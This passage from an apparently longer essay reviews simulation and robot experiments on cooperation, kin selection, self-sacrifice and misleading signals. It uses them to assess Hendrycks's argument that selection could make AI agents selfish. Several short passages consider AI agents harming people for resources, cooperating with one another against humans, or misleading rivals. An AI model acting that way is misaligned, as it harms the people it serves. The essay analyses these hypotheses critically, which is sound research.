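The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a cheat that compete for the same gap. The cooperator loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, or kc in total. But because cooperators cluster, it has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the cheat, which brings it an extra b. It therefore has the advantage if b is greater than kc.

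With four neighbours and a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 passes the test. The cooperator gains 5 from its extra cooperating neighbour and loses 4, so it ends up 1 ahead of the cheat. A benefit of 3 fails, because the cooperator gains 3, loses 4 and ends up 1 behind. With ten neighbours, even a benefit of 5 would be much too small. Under this rule, local interaction would help cooperative AI agents only if each dealt mainly with a few others.

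It also matters how individuals replace one another. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* lists three versions of the rule:

| How replacement works | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|
| A random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the gap | b/c > k |
| A random individual keeps its own strategy or imitates a neighbour, with higher payoffs more likely to win | b/c > k + 2 |
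| An individual with a high payoff reproduces first, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never |

A benefit of 5 was enough in the earlier example with four neighbours, but imitation requires more than 6. In the third case, no benefit is large enough, because a cooperator can spread only by replacing a neighbouring cheat that it is already helping. That help cancels the advantage the cooperator gets from having more cooperators among its other neighbours, so the cooperator ends up worse off by whatever it gives up to help.

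These rules assume that everyone has the same number of neighbours. If that number differs between communities in a network, the same paper replaces k with an average. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* reports that when payoffs strongly affect reproduction, cooperators can survive considerably better in networks where some individuals have many more connections than others.

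### When neighbours compete with one another

Local interaction can fail to sustain cooperation because those who receive help also compete with the helper's offspring. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed that this competition can exactly cancel the advantage of living among relatives in "viscous" populations, where offspring tend to stay near where they were born.

In the simplest version of his model, N mothers live on each patch and reproduce asexually. A mother who helps has c fewer offspring, but her help produces b extra offspring, shared equally among everyone on the patch, including her. A fraction s of all offspring stay, and the rest move to distant patches. The offspring on each patch then compete for its N breeding places.

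Taylor counted every offspring that the act adds or removes, weighted by its relatedness to the helper:

W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

R is the helper's average relatedness to offspring born on her patch, including her own. The first two terms are the cost and the benefit, and the third is the effect of local competition. Of the extra b − c offspring, a fraction s stay and displace others from breeding places, and a fraction s of those displaced were also born on the patch.

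R depends on s as well, since relatives live together more often if fewer offspring leave:

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)s²R

Two offspring have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are related only if both of their mothers were born on the patch. Putting this value of R into the first equation shows that W is positive only if

b/N > c

Selection favours helping only if the mother's own share of the benefit exceeds what she loses by helping. It therefore favours helping only when it would also do so among strangers, and neither s nor R affects the result.

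Suppose a patch has five mothers, half the offspring stay and c is 1. R is then 0.25, so without competition any benefit above 4 would be enough. With competition, a benefit of 4.5 is too small, because the terms (−1 for c, +1.125 for helping relatives and about −0.22 for competition) add up to less than zero. The benefit has to be more than 5. If 90% of offspring stay, R rises to about 0.57, but the threshold is still 5 because the added competition exactly cancels the added advantage of helping relatives.

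The result depends on when individuals help one another. If young organisms help one another just before they leave home, many of those they help go on to compete elsewhere. Taylor calculated that if each mother has ten young that interact at this stage, selection can favour helping even when the helper gets back only slightly more than a tenth of what it gives up.

Cooperators can also avoid this problem if successful groups send out more offspring. Biologists call this hard selection, as opposed to soft selection, in which every group contributes equally to the next generation. In the earlier example of two groups, cooperators rose from 50% to 57% of the population. If each group had been cut back to 100 members before mixing, cooperators would have fallen to 48%. *Promotion of cooperation in deme-structured populations with growth-merging dynamics* (2026) similarly finds that cooperation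 can increase in a model where groups repeatedly grow, merge and shrink, but only with hard selection.

### When spatial structure reduces cooperation

Not every cooperative task is a prisoner's dilemma. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, compared it with the other main model of cooperation, the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both can go home if either one clears it. If both shovel, they split the work. With a benefit of 3 for getting home and a total cost of 2 for clearing the road, the payoffs are:

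| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who shovels receives | 2 | 1 |
| Driver who stays in the car receives | 3 | 0 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Cooperators therefore survive even in a well-mixed population. With these numbers, half the population ends up cooperating, since at that point both types receive 1.5 on average.

Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that putting this game on a grid often reduced the share of cooperators, and could eliminate them if the cost was high enough. A cooperator gains something even beside a cheat, so cooperators spread in thin branches instead of compact clusters. This leaves many of them next to cheats, and whenever the two meet, the cheat gets 3 and the cooperator 1.

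### Replicators and parasites on a grid

Nowak and May's individuals could only cooperate or cheat, whereas the programs in Stringmol could also evolve new ways of copying and of resisting parasites. Hickinbotham and colleagues put these programs on a grid of 12,500 cells with its opposite edges joined. A program could react only with programs in the eight surrounding cells, and each new copy needed an empty cell nearby. The team ran the experiment 20 times, starting with 100 handwritten replicators. They compared a nearly square grid with a long one, and compared placing the replicators in a compact block with scattering them in 50 pairs.

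In the runs that ended in extinction, fast-copying parasites generally overwhelmed the population before the programs had formed a protective pattern. In the eight runs where the population survived, the replicators formed moving waves, spreading into empty space at the front while parasites outcompeted them at the back.

The surviving replicators then evolved ways to reduce the parasites' advantage, such as copying more slowly. Before copying its partner, a replicator would overwrite its own code with an identical version. This added the same delay whether the partner was a short parasite or a long replicator, which made the relative difference in their copying times smaller. For example, if copying takes one step per instruction, a 20-instruction parasite takes a third as long to copy as a 60-instruction replicator. If the replicator spends 60 steps rewriting itself first, the times become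 80 and 120 steps, so the parasite takes two thirds as long.

Parasites won in 12 runs and were contained in eight. But the team didn't vary how far programs or their offspring could travel, so the evidence that the grid made the difference comes from comparing these runs with earlier well-mixed ones. The two sets of runs also differed in whether programs needed energy to carry out their instructions.

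Colizzi and Hogeweg tested the effect of mixing more directly in *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation*. Individuals on a grid evolved how much to produce of a public good, a resource that others nearby can also use. Each unit brought a benefit of 10. Production kept rising at costs of up to 1.5, but at costs between 2 and 3, more selfish individuals spread until production was barely enough for the population to survive.

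At still higher costs, production rose again, and the population split into a cooperative line and a selfish line. Selfish individuals invaded groups of cooperators but died out where they had replaced the cooperators, and other cooperators then spread into the empty space. This pattern depended on local interaction. When the researchers mixed the population enough to break it up, only selfish individuals had an advantage, and the whole population died out.

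### Secreted public goods in Aevol

Aevol is an evolution simulator with genomes modelled on those of bacteria. Its organisms have metabolic genes, which help them grow, and can evolve secretion genes, which release a public good. The public good spreads to neighbouring organisms and gradually breaks down.

Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013), in *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, first rewarded secretion directly. They chose 50 organisms that secreted a lot, started several populations from each, and then imposed a fitness penalty on secretion. Secretion fell sharply in every case, even though the organisms lived in a spatially structured world. Descendants of some ancestors consistently stopped secreting, while descendants of others kept secreting a little.

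The difference came from how the genes were arranged. Some secretion genes overlapped with metabolic genes or were switched on by the same signal. A mutation that disabled one of these secretion genes was more likely to damage the organism's metabolism too, so the resulting cheat grew poorly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of unexpected results from such experiments, describes the secretion genes as "hiding" behind the metabolic ones.

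Frénoy and colleagues evolved cooperation from organisms that didn't secrete, varying how much secretion reduced an organism's fitness but leaving mixing and diffusion unchanged. When they compared genomes, links between secretion and metabolic genes were unusually common if the reduction was large, but not if it was small. Cheats took over completely in some populations and spread widely in the rest, where the arrangement of genes preserved a little cooperation.

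Misevic, Frénoy and colleagues (2015), in *Shape matters*, varied the spatial structure. They compared a 100 by 100 grid with a 4 by 2,500 strip, which has the same number of cells. Organisms evolved to secrete more on the square grid, although the strip might seem better for cooperators because distant groups are more isolated from one another there.

In both worlds, patches of cooperators appeared, grew and eventually disappeared after cheats invaded. Patches on the strip had less room to grow. A patch that starts as one cell and spreads by one cell in every direction at each step would cover 441 cells on the square grid after ten steps, but only 84 on the strip. Cooperation was more common where patches could grow larger before cheats invaded. The result also held in a version where organisms played a cooperation game instead of secreting anything.

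A public good can spread further than the organisms that produce it, so a producer surrounded by its own offspring may still help cheats. Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, found that the success of cooperation in their model depended on the benefit, the cost, and how much of the public good stayed with the producer and its immediate neighbours. In *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells*, which models cells that release a substance others need to grow, producers were rarer when the substance spread further. Producers and non-producers could coexist under more conditions when it stayed nearby.

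### Programs that can steal energy

In a September 2026 experiment, programs in a well-mixed population evolved to steal relatively little from one another. The experiment, reported in *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), started with 16,384 random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code. As in the earlier soups of random code, a program reproduced by overwriting its partner. But each instruction used one unit of energy, and a program with more energy than its partner ran faster.

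Every program received 24 units of energy per round and could carry out an instruction called STEAL, which took energy from its partner but lost a fifth of it. The shortest handwritten replicator used 11 units, leaving a surplus of 13. If one program stole 10 units and the other stole nothing, the thief would end up with 21 and its victim with 3. If both stole 10, each would have 11 instead of 13. Stealing therefore brought in more energy whatever the partner did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

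Programs were paired either at random or only with one of their four neighbours on a grid. When every program received the same amount of energy, stealing stayed low in both cases as the programs evolved. Programs that didn't steal built up reserves, which let them run faster in later rounds. One such program overwrote a thief before the thief had finished running.

The team used a simpler model to investigate why cheats hadn't won, and found that the order of events could reverse the result. Cheats took over when reproduction depended on the energy agents held after an interaction, because they could use what they had just taken, but cooperators took over when it depended on the energy agents held beforehand. The usual argument that cheats win in a well-mixed population depends on a payoff quickly turning into more copies. In the Z80 experiment, programs evolved their own ways of copying,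 so a payoff didn't necessarily have that effect.

Thieves persisted even when levels of stealing were low. In one set of well-mixed runs, the researchers made stealing easier to evolve by reducing it to a single-byte instruction. Thieves made up between 17% and 21% of programs on average, depending on how efficient stealing was. Only about 12% of completely random 32-byte programs would contain any given one-byte instruction, so selection had clearly not removed stealing.

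Jha and colleagues also define cooperation narrowly. A program counts as cooperative if it doesn't steal energy while copying itself, even though it still destroys its partner's code. The experiment is evidence about restraint in taking a shared resource, but not about whether programs evolve to help others survive.

Local interaction made a larger difference when some places received much more energy than others. On the grid, efficient replicators evolved in energy-rich areas and then spread to poorer ones. In well-mixed populations, the programs stayed simpler and had less energy, though the researchers don't report that thieves took over.

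The team also rewarded programs for solving sums, either alone or using a number held by their partner. Once one program had solved the joint task, its partner could solve its own task, which left the partner with seven units of reward and the first program with two, or solve the joint task, which left both with six. When free energy was scarce, programs evolved to favour the joint task even though the second solver earned less from it. They solved it significantly more often on the grid than in well-mixed populations.

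## Whether relatedness sustains cooperation

On a grid, relatives end up together because offspring stay near their parents. Relatives can also live in family groups or recognise one another. In each case, kin selection depends on how often the benefits of help reach others that carry the same trait.

### Deriving Hamilton's rule

A simple model shows where Hamilton's rule, rb > c, comes from. Each individual meets one partner, and a share p of the population are altruists, which give up c offspring so that their partner has b more. With probability r, the two partners have the same version of the trait because they are relatives. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the competing population. If everyone would leave w offspring without any helping, the averages are:

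Altruist: w − c + b[r + (1 − r)p]

Non-altruist: w + b(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rb − c.

Suppose w is 2, c is 1, b is 5, r is 0.25 and 10% of the population are altruists. An altruist then has an altruistic partner 32.5% of the time, and a non-altruist has one 7.5% of the time. On average, altruists leave 2 − 1 + 1.625 = 2.625 offspring and non-altruists leave 2 + 0.375 = 2.375, so altruists leave 0.25 more. If b were 3, they would leave 0.25 fewer. The difference does not depend on the share of altruists, so the threshold is the same whether they are rare or common.

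The model assumes that help has the same cost and benefit whoever the partner is. Biologists have long argued about how far the rule holds without such assumptions. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish several versions, including a general one that is always true and an approximate one that assumes weak selection, meaning the trait makes only a small difference to reproduction. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that in the general version r, b and c are statistics describing a particular population, so the rule covers every case of natural selection, even when r is zero. No experiment could refute that version, but an experiment can test whether the rule predicts what evolves when the experimenter fixes b and c in advance and selection is strong.

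### Relatedness and the competing population

Relatedness differs from overall similarity because it depends on who else is competing. If a computer's memory holds 1,000 identical programs, every partner is the same as a random member of the population, and selection has no differences to act on.

Suppose a mutation stops one program from helping. The mutant still shares almost all its code with the others, but if programs meet at random, its descendants spread, as those of any cheat would. If each program's descendants instead stay in their own group, the mutant's descendants can get help only from one another, so they get none. Their group then shrinks relative to the others, as long as the groups compete.

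Knowing that two programs, or two copies of an AI model, are identical therefore doesn't tell us whether selection will preserve help between them.

### A test with foraging robots

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulations of a small wheeled robot. In an arena half a metre wide, eight robots earned rewards by pushing eight food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 adjustable connections controlled each robot. Two of its outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept a reward of c for an item or gave the other seven robots a reward of b to divide.

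The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. For a relatedness of 1, all eight robots in a group had the same genome. For a relatedness of about 0.25, three robots had one genome, three had another and two had a third, so two robots picked at random from the group were clones a quarter of the time. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, which gave 25 treatments. They ran each treatment 20 times for 500 generations, with 200 groups in each population.

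Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome in every treatment. When r was greater than c/b, the robots evolved to share most of their food, and when r was smaller, they kept nearly all of it. When the two were equal, sharing and keeping food spread a robot's genes equally well. Average sharing stayed close to its starting level of 50%, but the variation between populations was more than ten times as large as in the other treatments.

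Unrelated robots shared almost nothing even when c/b was only 0.01. At that ratio, an item was worth 100 times as much to the group if its collector shared it. Groups would have done far better if every robot had shared, but selection favoured the robots that kept what they collected.

The rule worked even though selection was often strong. When the team tested single mutations in two of the treatments, about four in ten changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25%. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on another of the robot's genes.

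But the design did satisfy one assumption of the simple model, because the value of an item never depended on how many other robots shared. All 1,600 robots also competed for places in the next generation, which avoided the local competition that can cancel the advantage of helping relatives, as in Taylor's model of patches. If each group had filled exactly eight of those places, sharing could not have spread. Sharing in a mixed group would have helped a robot's only rivals, and a group of clones would have had no genetic differences for selection to act on.

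### The rise and fall of kin-cheaters

Waibel and colleagues made new groups of clones every generation. In Avida, mutation produces cheats within families, and the families have to survive them. Goings, Clune, Ofria and Pennock studied this in a 2004 paper, *Kin Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*.

In some strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, cells can burst and release a toxin that kills nearby competitors. The cell's relatives are usually resistant and gain from having fewer rivals. *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) reports that Goings and colleagues saw self-sacrifice modelled on this behaviour evolve in Avida, although the organisms could not communicate. It was most likely to evolve when offspring stayed near their parents, and less likely in well-mixed populations.

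A kin-cheater is an organism that receives help from its relatives but gives less than they do. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, use a thought experiment to explain why kin-cheaters become more common and then decline. The argument is easy to follow with the values from their version of Avida, in which an organism lost 5 units of energy for each donation it made and gained 50 for each one it received.

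Suppose that every member of a family gives ten donations and receives ten. Each gains 500 units, spends 50 and ends up 450 ahead. A mutant that gives only two still receives ten and ends up 490 ahead, so its descendants replace its close relatives. But only other cheats then treat these descendants as kin, so each gives two donations, receives two and ends up only 90 ahead. More distant families, whose members are still 450 ahead, gradually replace the cheats.

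A mutant that gives more than its relatives loses to them at first, so it needs luck to survive the few generations until its descendants no longer count those relatives as kin. After that, its family has an advantage.

Cheats therefore keep appearing, but each can exploit only the organisms that recognise it as a relative. Altruism lasts only if families without cheats keep forming. Clune and colleagues argue that this kind of kin-based altruism could not survive in a well-mixed population.

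### How accurately altruists choose recipients

Kinship is an imperfect guide to who carries an altruistic trait, because offspring don't always inherit it. Clune and colleagues gave Avida organisms different ways of choosing whom to help, to see which ones selection favoured. They ran each experiment 50 times, starting each run with 3,600 identical organisms that helped nobody. Mutation could insert instructions for donating energy to one of the eight neighbouring organisms, and each organism could donate up to 100 times in its life. The organisms mated at random, and their offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' code.

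| Who could receive a donation | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Any neighbour | Selection acted against donating |
| A parent or offspring | Organisms donated almost 100 times each |
| A neighbour fewer than 15 changes away in a genome of 100 instructions | Organisms donated about 90 times each in this way, and fewer than ten times to parents or offspring |
| A neighbour that had the same donation instruction and used it at least once | This method lost to donating by genetic similarity |
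| A neighbour that used the same instruction at least 100 times | This method beat similarity and kinship |
| A neighbour that used the same instruction exactly as often as the donor | This method beat similarity and kinship |

Selection acted against indiscriminate donations even though offspring stayed near their parents and each donation gave the recipient ten times what the donor gave up. In this setting, living among relatives was not enough to sustain cooperation, and organisms also had to be selective about whom they helped.

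Biologists call a gene a "green beard" if it gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. Clune and his colleagues expected a green beard to beat every other method because it identifies altruists directly. It failed when organisms could qualify for help with a single donation. One that donated once could receive as much help as one that donated 100 times, so selection favoured donating the minimum. When the researchers raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, the organisms evolved to make about that many and hardly any more.

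Kinship and genetic similarity partly avoid this problem, because organisms with similar genomes tend to be about equally generous. Requiring an exact match avoids it completely, because a mutant that gives less loses its partners immediately. With this rule, donations stayed near the maximum for thousands of generations. Exact matching also won when offspring landed in random places, so it didn't depend on having relatives nearby.

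The mark in the green-beard experiments was also unusually hard to fake. Before adding a new organism to the population, the software ran it separately to check whether it really used the donation instruction, a check that living things don't undergo. The researchers doubt that exact matching occurs in nature, because a mutation in a single gene would have to change the mark, the amount of help and the choice of recipients at once.

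### Self-sacrifice that harms outsiders

As the exploding bacteria show, an organism can help its relatives by harming non-relatives. In *Suicidal selection*, Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019) compared this with direct help. They gave Avida organisms access to an instruction that had a 5% chance of killing any organism that ran it. In one treatment, the death gave the offspring of nearby relatives five times as much processor time. In another, it cut the processor time of nearby non-relatives' offspring to a fifth. "Nearby" meant within two cells, and "relatives" were organisms whose genomes differed from the dead organism's in at most three of 100 instructions. In control runs, the death affected no other organism.

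After about 2,000 generations, 12.5% of organisms attempted to sacrifice themselves if this helped relatives, and 7.1% if it harmed non-relatives, compared with only 0.09% in the controls. Actual deaths were much rarer, because 95% of attempts had no effect. But the organisms had no other way of gaining processor time, so the effect on relatives was enough for self-sacrifice to evolve.

The team then changed how different two organisms could be and still count as relatives. When every organism counted, both kinds of sacrifice almost disappeared. There were no non-relatives to harm, and helping relatives now also helped cheats, which lacked the sacrifice instruction. Early in those helping runs, each death benefited an average of 18 neighbouring cheats, compared with about five under the original limit. When only exact copies counted, 7.6% of organisms attempted the helping version and 7.3%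 the harmful one.

Johnson and colleagues found that selection can also aim the harm more accurately at competitors. They let mutation add an instruction that measured how many of the surrounding cells held relatives. An organism could use it to avoid exploding when most of its neighbours were relatives and the explosion would kill few competitors. By the end of the runs, organisms typically used the sensing instruction once and attempted to explode twice, but almost never ran a control instruction that did nothing. Organisms that could sense their relatives killed more competitors per explosion and outcompeted those that exploded without this information.

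A trait for harming outsiders spreads only if its carriers' relatives gain enough of what the outsiders lose. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 organisms carry an exploding trait. One of them explodes, killing itself and the non-carriers in all 24 cells around it. Nine carriers are left among 975 organisms, so their share falls from 1% to 0.92%. If offspring from random parts of the population fill the 25 empty places, the share stays at 0.92% on average. But if the carriers' offspring fill just two of those places, it rises to 1.1%. This is likely when organisms reproduce locally, because the nearest survivors are often relatives of the one that exploded.

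These results refute the claim that selection always makes individuals selfish, but Hendrycks doesn't make that claim. He argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic to other species, and he counts a sacrifice for relatives, such as a worker bee's, as selfish. The exploding organisms fit this description closely, since the explosion that helps their relatives also kills unrelated organisms.

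They are weaker evidence that such behaviour would arise unaided, because the researchers wrote the instructions for telling relatives from outsiders and sparing the relatives. Mutation and selection determined only whether organisms acquired these instructions and how they used them. The organisms also competed with outsiders for the same cells. A lineage of AI agents would gain in this way from harming people only if it could take over resources people had been using.

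### Help for non-relatives

Some of these experiments did produce help for unrelated individuals. In the robot groups with a relatedness of 0.25, on average three quarters of a robot's group-mates were not its clones. The robots could not recognise their clones, and any reward a robot gave up went equally to all seven others. When sharing reduced a robot's own fitness by a small enough amount, the robots evolved to share nearly everything. Most of the benefit went to unrelated robots, but the quarter that went to clones was enough to make sharing spread. This kind of generosity depends on individuals being unable to direct help to their relatives, and in Avida selection favoured organisms that chose their recipients more accurately.

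Exact matching also led organisms to help others that were barely related to them in the ordinary sense. Donors and recipients were on average 53 changes apart in genomes of 100 instructions, compared with 14 when organisms donated to parents and offspring. But only organisms that carried the same altruistic trait received help, and sharing that trait made them close relatives for the purposes of Hamilton's rule.

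Help can also evolve between unrelated agents if the helper gains from it too. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* calls this cooperation, to distinguish it from altruism. It describes an arena where ten robots could push two kinds of token to a wall. One robot could push a small token by itself and earn a point. Pushing a large token took at least two robots and earned every robot in the group a point.

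According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, robots evolved to push large tokens together, whether or not they were related, when the arena held only large tokens. When it also held small tokens, related robots still worked together on the large ones, but unrelated robots pushed the small ones instead, which earned them more individually.

Unrelated agents might also help one another if they could expect help in return. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* began with robots that had no memory and so could not repay anyone. The researchers evolved populations of 100 robots for 500 generations, in ten runs with clones as partners and ten with random partners. Clones evolved to help each other often. Unrelated robots helped less often than blind robots would have by chance, so they were actively avoiding helping.

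Help among relatives also does not necessarily lead to reciprocity among strangers. *Kin selection may inhibit the evolution of reciprocation* (2003) describes a simulation that allowed both, and suggests that kin selection may hinder reciprocity, although some researchers had claimed that it could help reciprocity evolve.

None of these experiments produced lasting help that reduced the helper's own number of copies and went only to individuals without the helper's trait. This supports Hendrycks's claim that kin selection gives AI agents no reason to make sacrifices for people. But Hamilton's rule measures cost, c, in copies, and helping does not always reduce the helper's copies. If people copy an agent because it helps them, c is below zero and the rule favours helping even when r is zero. That agent is like an unrelated robot in an arena with only large tokens. If it could get more copies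 by ignoring people, it would be like the same robot in an arena that also had small tokens.

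## What evolves among neural-network agents in simulated worlds

The robots used to test Hamilton's rule pushed food around an arena, controlled by small neural networks. Other researchers have put agents controlled by neural networks into simulated worlds, where the agents look for food, meet, fight and have offspring. An agent's network turns what it senses into actions, and its offspring inherit the network, or instructions for building one, with mutations. The agents in these experiments resemble AI agents more closely than those in other classical artificial-life experiments do, although their networks are tiny.

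Simulated worlds are also a natural place to look for behaviour resembling power-seeking, though strictly power-seeking can't occur there because the agents have no assigned task. An agent might hoard more than it needs to survive and reproduce, keep others out of a territory, or attack others and take what they have. Designers decide whether any of this is possible, and selection then determines how often agents do it instead of feeding or mating.

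### Polyworld

Larry Yaeger built one of the first such worlds while working at Apple. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes a flat plain where food grows at random. Each agent sees the world from its own position as a strip of coloured pixels. The strip, the agent's energy level and a random number are the inputs to a network of up to about 200 neurons. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the agent's view and the brightness of a patch on its body.

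The connections between an agent's neurons change during its life through Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. Genes set how densely groups of neurons connect and how fast they learn, but offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

Two agents reproduce if they overlap and both activate their mating neurons. The child's genome is a mix of theirs, with mutations. An agent can also attack any agent it overlaps. The damage depends on the attacker's size, strength and energy, and on how strongly it activates its fighting neuron. Every action and every neuron uses energy. Agents that die turn into food.

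Fitness in Polyworld is implicit only once a population can replace itself through births. Until then, the program may add new agents, some of them bred from the agents that score highest on a measure that rewards eating, mating, moving and living long. Some populations never became self-sustaining, and Yaeger describes only those that did.

Two groups of agents did not need to attack other agents. The "frenetic joggers", the first to succeed, ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and to mate. *Polyworld Movies*, a page of video clips from the system, notes that food and potential mates were plentiful in their world. The "edge runners" circled the border of their world, where they kept meeting mates and the remains of other runners.

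### The indolent cannibals

Polyworld's best-known population, the "indolent cannibals", stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with one another, fought, killed, and ate the dead. People often retell this as parents breeding children for food.

Under the early rules, parents didn't have to supply a newborn's starting energy, so every birth added energy to the world and parents could gain by eating their young. Suppose a newborn holds 40 units, and its parents use 10 to mate, kill it and eat it. They end up 30 units ahead if they didn't supply the 40, but 10 behind if they did. Once Yaeger made parents supply the energy, the cannibals dwindled to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where agents that steered badly tended to collect.

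Populations of this kind still evolved when Yaeger removed the food that dead agents normally left behind. He concluded that agents benefited from staying put mainly because there was always a mate nearby. An observer who looked only at the killing would therefore have been wrong about what selection favoured.

Other populations varied more. In a world with deadly edges, "dervishes" survived by turning rapidly, which kept them from falling off. Their level of fighting rose and fell in waves that spread through whole groups. Yaeger thought this resembled tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. He based this on the agents' colours, which show how strongly they are fighting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

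Some agents fled when attacked, and others fought back. One clip shows an agent that ignores a peaceful neighbour and then runs from one that attacks it. In the latest run he described, some agents circled food while eating it, and others followed one another in small swarms.

Yaeger's results show that both hostile and peaceful ways of living can evolve from the same basic actions. They can't show how often each evolves, because he didn't count how many worlds produced fighters and he kept changing the program between runs.

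### Brains that were good enough

In a later, more systematic study of Polyworld, *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) measured the complexity of the agents' neural activity, which is high when parts of a network specialise but also work together. They ran ten worlds with selection and repeated each without it, keeping the timing of births and deaths the same but choosing the parents and the dying agents at random.

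For about the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without. It then levelled off under selection, and by about step 7,000 the randomly drifting populations had overtaken the selected ones. According to the researchers, the selected agents had evolved a "good enough" way of living, and selection then worked against changes to it. In three of the ten worlds, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had appeared. When the researchers rewarded complexity itself, it reached about three times the usual level, but the agents just spun around.

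So in seven of the ten worlds, selection did not keep producing more elaborate agents, even though the agents competed for food and could kill one another.

### Hawks, doves and groups

Biologists have a simple model of when fighting pays, the hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith made famous. Two animals want a resource worth 4. A hawk always fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, one gets the resource and the other suffers an injury that costs 10. The average payoffs are:

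| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk receives | −3 | 4 |
| Dove receives | 0 | 2 |

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common. The two do equally well when 40% of the population are hawks. If an injury reduces a player's payoff by 20 instead of 10, that share falls to 20%.

A third strategy, "bourgeois", fights for a place it already holds but gives way when it is the intruder. Bourgeois animals never fight one another, and each gets 2 on average. A lone hawk among them would average only 0.5, so hawks cannot spread. A population can end up with territories but no fighting.

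The model takes the strategies and payoffs as given. In *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, Turchin and Burtsev (2006) asked whether such strategies would appear if nobody programmed them. They gave their agents a few sensors, a set of elementary actions and a neural network connecting the two. The network controls when an agent moves, eats, fights and produces offspring, according to the Computational Model Library entry of the same name, which holds the program's code.

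Peaceful doves, aggressive hawks and territorial "bourgeois" agents all evolved using the same small set of actions. Agents also evolved two strategies that were new to the researchers, in which they cooperated to attack or to defend themselves.

The cooperative strategies depended on a design feature that let agents perceive inherited markers on one another and so tell likely relatives from strangers. In Clune and colleagues' Avida experiments, too, help evolved only when organisms were selective about whom they helped. But agents that recognise their own group can also join forces to attack another. Hendrycks expects something similar of AI agents that cooperate with one another but not with people.

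### Misleading signals

An agent can also get more food by misleading its rivals. Müller's group expects deception to evolve reliably, and robot experiments are better evidence on this than Tierra's parasites.

In an experiment published in 2007 by Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues, simulated robots foraged in colonies of ten. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see but which had no fixed meaning. The experimenters defined fitness by awarding points for time spent at the food and deducting points for time spent at the poison.

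The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether selection acted on individual robots or whole colonies. Helpful signals evolved when the robots were clones or when selection acted on whole colonies. Robots in some populations lit up near food, which attracted other robots, while those in other populations lit up near poison, which kept other robots away.

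When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to emit blue light away from the food, which drew rivals to the wrong place. Their colonies did worse than colonies of robots that couldn't emit blue light.

Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller followed this up in 2009 with robots that competed for a single food source. At first the robots emitted light at random. But as they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the light was brightest there. This guided other robots to the food and increased competition for those already feeding. Selection soon favoured robots that emitted less light near the food.

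But the robots never stopped emitting light entirely. As the light revealed less about where the food was, a robot gained less by hiding its light. Eventually selection against the remaining signals became so weak that mutation could maintain them, and the robots continued to vary in how they used their lights.

These robots had no concept of a rival or of a false belief, and no aims to hide, yet they evolved to give others false information or none. Misleading signals evolved when unrelated individuals competed for the same food, but honest ones evolved in the same arena when the researchers changed who competed with whom. It is therefore too strong to say that selection "reliably" produces misleading signals unless those conditions are common.

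### Larger worlds without a score

In the robot experiments, as in most evolutionary robotics, researchers reset the arena every generation and let the best scorers reproduce. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) instead ran a large grid world continuously, without resets or selection by score, so later generations lived with whatever earlier ones had left. Each agent had a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one moment to the next. Whether an agent reproduced depended on the state of its body, which depended on what it had consumed, and its offspring appeared nearby.

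Under these rules the agents evolved to forage together without exhausting the resources they shared, which is nearly the opposite of grabbing as much as possible. A world without resets makes this more likely, because agents that strip the land around them leave less food for their offspring.

Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *JaxLife*, a simulated world containing programmable systems, in which agents evolved rudimentary forms of communication, agriculture and tool use. An agent that farms adds to the supply of food instead of taking it from others. Farming could evolve only because the designers had built a world that allowed it, just as Yaeger had built one in which agents could kill.

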